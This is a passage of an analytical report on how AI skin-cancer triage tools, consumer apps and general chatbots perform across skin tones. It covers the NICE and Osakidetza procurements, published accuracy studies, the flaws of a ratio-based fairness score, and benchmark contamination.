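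A remote review by NHS staff is inexpensive. NICE puts its cost at £8.20 per referral, on top of £30 for DERM, so a service with 200 dark-skinned patients a year would pay about £1,640 for the checks. However, dermatologists who see only images can also miss cancers. The three who judged the Stanford photographs often missed them on dark skin.

The protection may not cover patients with type IV skin. NICE defines black or brown skin as types V and VI, and DERM's label also advises caution only for those types, on the grounds that the company tested it mostly on types I–IV. But in 2025 NICE described the evidence as mostly about types I–III. Many people with brown skin have type IV, and a hospital could follow the guidance and still let DERM discharge them without a review.

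The company's best argument for DERM is that the existing system already fails dark-skinned patients. The company told NICE that doctors wrongly send a third of high-risk skin cancers to routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to a year, and that Black and Asian patients are more often on those lists. If DERM saved dermatologists time on urgent cases, these patients could be seen sooner.

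There is little sign so far that AI triage reliably speeds up diagnosis. *Real-world effectiveness of artificial-intelligence-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 NHS trusts before and after they began using an AI triage system. The share of urgent patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis did not consistently fall, and at some trusts it rose. Carson and colleagues did not measure routine waits, which matter most for the company's argument.

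### The evidence NICE still requires

Skin Analytics has to supply the missing evidence by 2028. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) originally proposed a study in which DERM and dermatologists would assess the same cases remotely. An expert panel would judge the correct diagnosis, or researchers would follow patients over time to find missed cancers. The study would include enough people of each skin color, with color ideally measured by a spectrophotometer.

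In March 2026, NICE changed the plan. Accuracy on skin types V–VI is still essential for a positive decision, and NICE still rates the evidence on it as "limited." But comparing DERM's accuracy with dermatologists' is now only supporting evidence. Instead of the accuracy study, NICE suggests comparing services with and without DERM, or a service before and after it adopts DERM. Hospitals can record skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale or another validated scale, and the suggested designs no longer mention having enough people of each skin color.

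The new study designs are better suited to measuring waiting times and workload than differences in performance between skin tones. A hospital could show that DERM halved its dermatologists' caseload even if its data included no confirmed cancers on dark skin.

### Quantus Skin

In 2022, Osakidetza, the Basque public health service, awarded a €1.6 million contract for medical-imaging AI to Transmural Biotech, a company owned by the private insurer Asisa. The contract required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. *Mole or cancer?* (June 2025), an investigation by the Spanish newsroom Civio, reports that Osakidetza chose two algorithms under the contract without consulting specialists. One was Quantus Skin, so the €1.6 million did not pay for that system alone.

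Quantus Skin estimates how likely a lesion is to be malignant. Family doctors would send the estimate and the image to a hospital dermatology department to help it decide whom to see first. A dermatologist would still be involved, but a patient with melanoma who got a low score could wait longer to be seen.

Transmural's first study used images from the internet and did not appear in a journal. Dermatologists at Ramón y Cajal Hospital in Madrid and optics researchers at Complutense University then ran a clinical test, with funding and technical help from the company, and published the results in the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*. The system correctly identified 38 of 55 melanomas and 142 of 177 benign lesions.

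| | Result | 95% Wilson interval | Contract minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 56–80% | 85% |
| Specificity | 80.2% | 74–85% | 85% |

The system missed 17 melanomas, or 31%. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall in sensitivity, because the whole confidence interval lies below 85%. A different threshold would not have met the contract's requirements, because sensitivity and specificity were both too low, and raising one would have lowered the other.

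The researchers defended a setting that favored specificity, because false alarms would crowd specialist clinics. Josep Malvehy, who directs the skin cancer unit at Barcelona's Hospital Clínic, told Civio that such a tool needs a sensitivity of at least 92% to 94%. Malvehy's argument is stronger for melanoma, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a missed melanoma can spread within months.

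The developers first trained Quantus Skin on about 56,000 images from the ISIC archive, then retrained it on images of 513 white patients from Ramón y Cajal. The ISIC images seldom have a recorded skin type, so the phrase "only white patients" in Civio's summary is certain only for the Ramón y Cajal images. But Transmural's chief executive, David Fernández Rodríguez, also described the training images as showing "Caucasian males and females."

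The clinical test did not compare the system's performance across skin tones, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, or measure how well it detects other skin cancers. The system's sensitivity on dark skin is unknown, so nobody has shown that it does worse there. Its results on a mostly white population were poor.

### How the developer and the health service replied

Fernández Rodríguez told Civio that the system had "worked much worse" in the Madrid test because the doctors had not followed the imaging instructions, and that its reliability improved once the images were properly cropped. Civio points out that the doctors were dermatologists who specialize in such photographs. The explanation is also a poor defense of a tool meant for family doctors. Fernández Rodríguez said that trials in the Basque Country had the same problem because primary care doctors lacked training in taking the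 images.

Fernández Rodríguez also cited the system's negative predictive value, which is high whenever melanoma is rare. In a clinic where 1% of lesions are melanomas, a system with Quantus Skin's measured accuracy would have a negative predictive value of 99.6%, compared with 99.0% for a program that called every lesion benign.

When asked about dark skin, Fernández Rodríguez said that the company was offering "a tool, with its limitations," and that Osakidetza was the one using it. Osakidetza did not explain to Civio why it had accepted results below the contract's minimum. In February 2025, it said that Quantus Skin had passed validation and was being integrated into its systems. It later told Civio that testing was continuing and that it would decide based on the results.

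More than 60,000 people in the Basque Country come from North or sub-Saharan Africa, and nearly 164,000 come from Latin America, where skin tones vary widely. According to the government register, the system needs no measures "to promote equality and non-discrimination". That claim is hard to defend for a population that includes these groups.

### How the two purchases compare

The table sets out what each service asked for and when.

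| | DERM in England | Quantus Skin in the Basque Country |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Can discharge patients from the urgent pathway | Helps dermatologists decide whom to see first |
| Evidence of accuracy | Trials and NHS data, which NICE reviewed five years after NHS use began | A contract minimum of 85%, which the published clinical test did not meet |
| Evidence on dark skin | Company must supply it by 2028 | None, and the register says no equality measures are needed |
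| Protection for dark-skinned patients | A professional reviews their results | No special measure |
| Checks after adoption | Company monitors accuracy and reports to NICE | Osakidetza was still testing in mid-2025 |

Both health services committed money before anyone had measured the systems' accuracy on dark skin. England's approach is still better, because NICE identified the gap, asked for a temporary safeguard and made the company responsible for collecting the missing evidence. NICE can withdraw its recommendation if the company fails to do so.

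However, England relies heavily on Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, to monitor the system's performance. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025) states that this monitoring is the company's obligation and that individual hospitals need not do any unless they agree to. NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the data, which could reduce the company's conflict of interest if the group examines the cancers by skin type.

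### Why one hospital's data cannot reveal a gap

Hospitals could hardly measure a skin-tone gap on their own, because they would see too few cancers in dark-skinned patients. If a service sees 10,000 patients a year, 2% of them have dark skin, and 1% of those have cancer, a year's data would contain 200 dark-skinned patients and only two cancers among them.

If the AI catches 95% of cancers on light skin but only 50% on dark skin, then one year in four it will catch both of that year's cancers on dark skin. The hospital would then record a sensitivity of 100% on dark skin, with a Wilson interval from 34% to 100%. If the AI caught 95% of cancers on dark skin too, the hospital would record the same result nine years out of ten.

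To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 75%, the hospital would need about 21 cancers on dark skin, which would take more than ten years to collect. If DERM assessed all of the UK's roughly 720,000 urgent referrals a year, the same rates would produce 144 such cancers a year, enough for this test in about two months. DermaSensor's post-market study, like a single hospital, has too few cancers on dark skin for such a test.

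Pooling data across hospitals is therefore essential, but the AI may change before enough cases accumulate. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) analyzed 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes from two NHS hospitals. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note in a commentary that the company modified the algorithm partway through the study. DERM's current version can also use ordinary photographs, so a perfect record with earlier versions may not apply to it. The company could test each new version on stored images of every confirmed cancer on dark skin, if it kept the kind of images that version needs.

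### Finding cancers in patients who were sent home

Measuring sensitivity requires finding the cancers that a system missed. A dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM flags, and a biopsy can confirm cancer. If DERM clears a lesion and nobody checks it, a cancer there stays undetected unless the patient returns or another doctor finds it.

Suppose that DERM caught 95 of 100 cancers on light skin and 70 of 100 on dark skin, a gap of 25 points. If four of the five missed cancers on light skin came to light during monitoring, but only ten of the 30 on dark skin did, the company would calculate

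light skin: 95 / (95 + 4) = 96%

dark skin: 70 / (70 + 10) = 87.5%

The measured gap would be 8.5 points, about a third of the real one. These numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible because doctors tend to diagnose skin cancer later in dark-skinned patients.

A second read by a dermatologist immediately finds some cancers that the AI missed. McLauchlan and colleagues' poster included only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed. But for lesions judged benign and never biopsied, they treated the dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist missed would count as a success. They also had no confirmed outcome for 26,183 of the 116,419 lesions.

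The evaluation at four NHS sites checked whether patients returned within six months of a dermatologist-approved discharge, and found no sign that any had been wrongly discharged. This check could miss slow-growing cancers, because six months is a short time for them to show and patients who have just received an all-clear have less reason to return. The evaluation found similar sensitivity across skin types but described this analysis as exploratory and recommended repeating it on a larger dataset.

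A better method would be to look up every discharged patient in the national cancer registry a few years later, which would catch cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. NICE's plan lists the registry as a possible data source. Researchers would need to check that each cancer was in the same place as the lesion DERM had cleared, and they would still miss cancers not yet diagnosed.

The required review of patients with skin types V–VI makes this easier, since a dermatologist sees every lesion that DERM clears in that group. It also means the data describe DERM backed by a dermatologist. If NICE later lets DERM discharge these patients without that review, the registry will be the main way to find its mistakes.

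### European rules on representative data

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires companies to have clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose and to keep collecting it after sale. It sets no minimum number of patients for each skin type. Skin Analytics says DERM complies with the regulation, and European clinics outside the UK have used the device since 2025.

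Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is more specific. It requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, but these duties will not apply to those devices until August 2027 at the earliest. The act does not apply to the NHS in England.

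Even when the duties take effect, people will be able to disagree about what counts as "representative". José Juan Pereyra Rodríguez, a dermatologist at Virgen del Rocío University Hospital in Seville, told Civio that if 90% of the local population has white skin, developers should train mainly on white skin. The hospital diagnoses about 150 melanomas a year, of which two or three are acral, the type that dark-skinned patients are most likely to have. Pereyra Rodríguez's team had too few acral melanomas to train its own research system on them, and estimates that collecting enough locally would take about 50 years. A dataset can therefore match a region's patients closely and still contain almost no acral melanomas.

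## Consumer apps and general chatbots tested from outside

A hospital that buys DERM can ask the company what images it trained the system on, but people who download a skin-checking app or send a photograph to a chatbot usually cannot find out, and neither can most researchers. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* describes an analysis of 41 skin apps, none of them FDA-approved, in which researchers criticized the lack of transparency in how developers had built the algorithms. General chatbot companies also rarely list their training images.

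Outsiders can therefore only guess from a product's behavior what its training data covers, and the same behavior can have several causes. When the Stanford team's HAM10000 model called nearly every lesion in DDI benign, the team could suspect the threshold and the change from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs, because they had trained the model. If the same model had been an app, testers would have seen only the missed cancers and could not have told whether its data lacked ordinary photographs, uncommon cancers or dark skin.

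### Ten apps from the app stores

In December 2026, researchers led by Northwestern Medicine published a test of ten apps they found by searching Apple's and Google's app stores. They uploaded clinic photographs from 193 patients at Northwestern and Memorial Sloan Kettering. Biopsies had confirmed 110 of the lesions as benign and 83 as precancerous or cancerous, including 20 melanomas, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026). The researchers wanted each app to flag at least 90% of the precancerous or cancerous lesions and clear at least 80% of the benign ones.

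None of the ten apps met the targets for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity ranged from about 42% to 96%, and specificity from 0% to 80%. Two apps met the sensitivity target, but they did so by flagging nearly every photograph, and one met the specificity target.

For melanoma alone, the apps' sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. The two apps that found all 20 melanomas had a specificity of 15% or less, according to the Russian news report *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026). Another app missed all 20, which the dermatologist Angela Lamb called "incredibly scary" in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Chance is unlikely to explain that result, because the 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 20 has an upper limit of 16%.

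Even an app that met both targets would raise many false alarms at home. If one in 200 of the lesions that people photograph is cancerous or precancerous, an app with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag about 45 lesions for each one that needs treatment. It would also wrongly label one in ten cancerous or precancerous lesions as harmless, and Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that lay users often follow wrong advice.

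The study can't show whether the apps work worse on dark skin. The researchers acknowledged that patients with darker skin were underrepresented, and there were only 83 concerning lesions to divide into subgroups. If a tenth of those were on dark skin, there would be about eight.

Comparing sensitivity alone could also be misleading, because an app that flags everything would seem fair, with 100% sensitivity on every skin tone, but would give nobody useful advice. Most of the apps in the study performed poorly even on a sample with little darker skin, so adding images of dark skin would not be enough to make them reliable.

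The test probably overstated the apps' accuracy, since trained staff took the photographs. *From ABCD to AI* reports that apps credited with 95% sensitivity in tests on stored images often struggle to reach 80% when members of the public use them. But the benign lesions may have been harder to classify than usual, since even these had worried a doctor enough to biopsy them.

The researchers did not name the apps, so consumers can't tell which one missed every melanoma. Of the 16 apps that first qualified for the study, six were no longer available by April 2026, so a finding about a particular app can be out of date before publication.

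Earlier evidence was no more reassuring. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, includes a 2020 review in which apps' sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97%. It lists skin tone as "not discussed" for both that review and one from 2018. *Advancements in Diagnosis* describes a study of 1,204 pigmented lesions in which the app SkinVision labeled 27 times as many "high risk" as dermatologists did, and its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.72.

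### Stronger models on harder cases

The apps may use old or weak models. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) summarizes a 2026 *JAMA Dermatology* study in which Anriot and colleagues tested stronger ones. They used 1,117 cases from an online dermoscopy test, deliberately including uncommon and difficult lesions and pictures of uneven quality. Each case had at least one ordinary photograph, one dermoscopic image, and facts about the patient and the lesion.

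From March 2023 to August 2025, 652 physicians took the test, some more than once. They judged 100 randomly selected cases, according to EMJ's *Experts Outperform AI in Real-World Skin Cancer Detection*. The researchers compared the physicians with an older neural network and two versions of the foundation model PanDerm, one using only dermoscopic images and the other also using the photographs and case facts.

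| | Accuracy across nine diagnostic categories |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, all information | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The better version of PanDerm beat the older network by 15.5 points and came within 2 points of the most experienced physicians. A modern model can do fairly well on difficult lesions when it has a dermoscopic image, which someone using a phone at home usually can't supply. The version with more information did worse, perhaps because the ordinary photographs varied too much to help or because the model combined the inputs badly.

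PanDerm was better at separating benign from malignant lesions than at naming the disease. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgment. But its specificity was 94% and its balanced accuracy 0.82, which together imply a sensitivity of only about 70%:

sensitivity = 2 × balanced accuracy − specificity = 2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70

At that threshold, PanDerm would miss about three in ten malignant lesions. Because its AUROC is 0.91, a lower threshold could catch many of them but would also cause more false alarms. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

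Neither LaGrego nor EMJ gives results by disease or skin tone, and an average over nine categories can hide a disease that the model almost never recognizes. The study supports the view that unusual cases are hard for AI, but these figures do not show whether PanDerm failed on rare diseases, poor images or particular patients. A table of results by diagnosis and skin type would help, though many of its cells would contain few cases.

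### General chatbots by skin tone

General chatbots accept a photograph of any skin condition, but most tests of how they perform across skin tones are small. The table shows three of these tests, with 95% Wilson intervals. The GPT-5.2 results come from Frederickson and colleagues, who used dermoscopic images.

| Model | Images per skin-tone group | Correct, lightest group | Correct, darkest group |
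|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2026 study) | 92 | 66% (56–75%) | 70% (60–78%) |
| ChatGPT | 34 | 29% (17–46%) | 18% (8–34%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (July 2025) | 29 | 24% (12–42%) | 28% (15–46%) |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because the images differed and the models could offer different numbers of diagnoses. None of the three tests provides clear evidence of a gap, but none could rule out a large one.

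The second row comes from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, which tested ChatGPT alongside three consumer apps. Across all four products, accuracy was 25.0% on light skin, 22.1% on types III–IV and 18.4% on dark skin. The difference between light and dark skin could easily be due to chance. Even if the 136 answers in each group were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 points in favor of dark skin to 16 in favor of light skin. The answers were not independent, because all four products assessed the same 34 images in each group.

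The products agreed with one another much more on types III–IV and on dark skin (kappas of 0.43 and 0.40) than on light skin (0.04). Since few answers were right, the products must often have been wrong about the same images. Their training data may share a gap, or those images may have been harder.

### Claude Sonnet 4 and a dermatology assistant

In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant* (2026), Mijares, Bisch and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Dermflow, a commercial assistant that asks patients questions before suggesting diagnoses. They ran Claude in July 2025, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The test used 87 public images: 60 of inflammatory or infectious conditions and insect bites from SCIN, and 27 of growths from DDI. Each of the three skin-tone groups had 29 images and the same mix of diseases.

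Dermflow's list of diagnoses included the right one for 86% of images, compared with 24% for Claude. However, Claude received only the photograph, while Dermflow could also ask for the patient's history. Mijares and colleagues designed the comparison this way to measure the value of collecting a history, so the result is weak evidence of which model is better at interpreting photographs.

The instructions may also have lowered Claude's score. They asked for up to four diagnoses, each more than 85% likely, plus one or two dangerous ones that might be less likely. If only one diagnosis can be correct, at most one can be more than 85% likely, so a model that followed the instructions literally would often list very few diagnoses.

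Dermflow's accuracy was similar across skin tones: 86% for types I–II, 90% for III–IV and 83% for V–VI. Mijares and colleagues suggest that patient histories make diagnosis fairer, because a family history of melanoma means the same whatever the patient's skin tone. This is plausible, but clinicians had written one typical history for each disease and used it for all three skin-tone groups. Dermflow may have relied on those histories and made little use of the photographs. Testing it on the histories alone would have checked this.

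The groups were also small. If Dermflow were 86% accurate on light skin, its accuracy on dark skin would have to fall to about 54% for a test with 29 images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The most worrying result concerned treatment plans. Mijares and colleagues gave both systems the correct diagnosis and the history Dermflow had collected, then asked each for a treatment plan. Two dermatologists rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them.

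| Average rating | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermflow | 4.20 | 3.99 | 3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.35 | 3.97 | 3.44 |

Both systems' plans scored significantly lower on dark skin, mainly for the SCIN conditions. Missed diagnoses can't be the cause. The systems may have given everyone much the same advice, even though treatments such as light therapy can work differently on dark skin and are more likely to darken it. Mijares and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about treating these diseases in dark-skinned patients. They also acknowledge that the reviewers may have judged plans for these patients more strictly.

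Showing the reviewers identical plans labeled with different skin types would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the ratings are weak evidence about the training data, though they are a reason to test treatment advice as well as diagnosis.

### A fairness score that poor models can pass

*DermoGPT* includes a benchmark that gives each model a fairness score out of 100, based on 654 multiple-choice questions. It appears to be a ratio:

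fairness score = 100 × accuracy in the worst group / accuracy in the best group

A model that is right 20% of the time in both groups scores 100, while one that is right 80% of the time in one group and 60% in the other scores 75, even though the second model is more accurate for both groups.

The published results include similar cases. The table compares fairness scores with accuracy on four-option DDI questions, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns give limits on the worst and best groups' accuracy, calculated from the other two columns. Overall accuracy must lie between the two groups' accuracies, so the worst group's can't be below overall accuracy times the fairness score, and the best group's can't be above overall accuracy divided by it. This assumes that both sets of questions were equally hard.

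| | Accuracy on DDI | Fairness score | Worst group, at least | Best group, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 86.0% | 94.0 | 81% | 91% |
| DermoGPT, final version | 63.0% | 93.9 | 59% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 79.9 | 47% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.9% | 97.3 | 53% | 56% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 39.5% | 92.4 | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 21.8% | 53.9 | 12% | 40% |

Nemotron-Nano has a much higher fairness score than Gemini, but Gemini is more accurate for every patient group. Gemini's accuracy is at least 47% in its worst group, while Nemotron-Nano's is at most 43% in its best. Qwen also has a higher fairness score than the dermatologists, although they were right far more often. All the general models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced several of them.

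The ratio is also noisy. If the questions are spread across DDI's three skin-tone groups, a program that guesses at random would get an average fairness score of about 82, higher than Gemini's. A model with a true accuracy of 60% in every group would average about 91 instead of 100, because measured accuracy would differ between groups by chance. The difference between DermoGPT's 93.9 and the dermatologists' 94.0 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and neither score proves that accuracy is equal across groups.

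At high accuracy, the ratio can make a serious difference look small. A model that is right for 98% of light-skinned patients and 94% of dark-skinned ones would score 96, although it is wrong three times as often on dark skin. Reporting each group's accuracy, with the number of images, avoids these problems. If a benchmark needs a single number, the worst group's accuracy is better, because a model that is equally poor for every group can't score well on it.

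### Public test images and training data

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading score if the model has already seen the test images. Developers of general models collect images and pages in bulk from the web, where researchers have posted skin photographs with their diagnoses. DDI appeared in 2022 and SCIN in 2024, so both were public before Claude Sonnet 4. Copies also appear in collections such as SkinCAP, so a developer who avoided the original collections could still pick up the images.

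This problem is called benchmark contamination. A model that has memorized a photograph's diagnosis can give the right answer without recognizing the disease. If it remembers a share m of the test images,

measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × accuracy on new photographs

Suppose a model is 60% accurate on new photographs of light skin and 40% accurate on those of dark skin. If half the test images in each group were also in its training data, and it labels all of those correctly, it will score 80% and 70%. The measured gap will be 10 points instead of 20, and both scores will be too high.

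DDI could be especially misleading, because fine-tuning on part of it closed the skin-tone gap in the Stanford team's models on the remaining photographs. A general model trained on DDI might seem fair on DDI's images but still perform unequally on patients at other clinics.

Contamination usually raises scores, so it is unlikely to explain low ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 24%, so it probably had not memorized many of the 87 images or could not use what it had memorized. Audits with public images are therefore better for identifying weak models than for confirming that a high-scoring model is accurate or fair.

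*DermoGPT*'s developers tried to prevent leakage between their own training and test images. They kept each patient's images on one side of the split and removed near-duplicates with perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short code that changes little when the file is resized or compressed. Their strict matching setting would probably miss many cropped or mirrored copies, which were common in Fitzpatrick17k. They also could not control the data used to train Gemini or Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model they built DermoGPT on.

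A model can score higher on images from the collections used in its training, even when the test images are not copies of the training images. On four-option questions from those collections, the final version of DermoGPT answered 89.6% correctly, compared with 85.0% for dermatologists. On questions from other collections, it answered 66.5% correctly, compared with 90.5% for dermatologists.

Outside testers can reduce the risk by using photographs that have never been online, as hospitals can do with their own records. Testers can also compare a model's accuracy on images published before and after its developer finished collecting data, matching the two sets by disease and skin tone. But testers have to upload private photographs to the company's servers, and unless the company agrees to delete them and not to train on them, it may use them to train the next version of the model.
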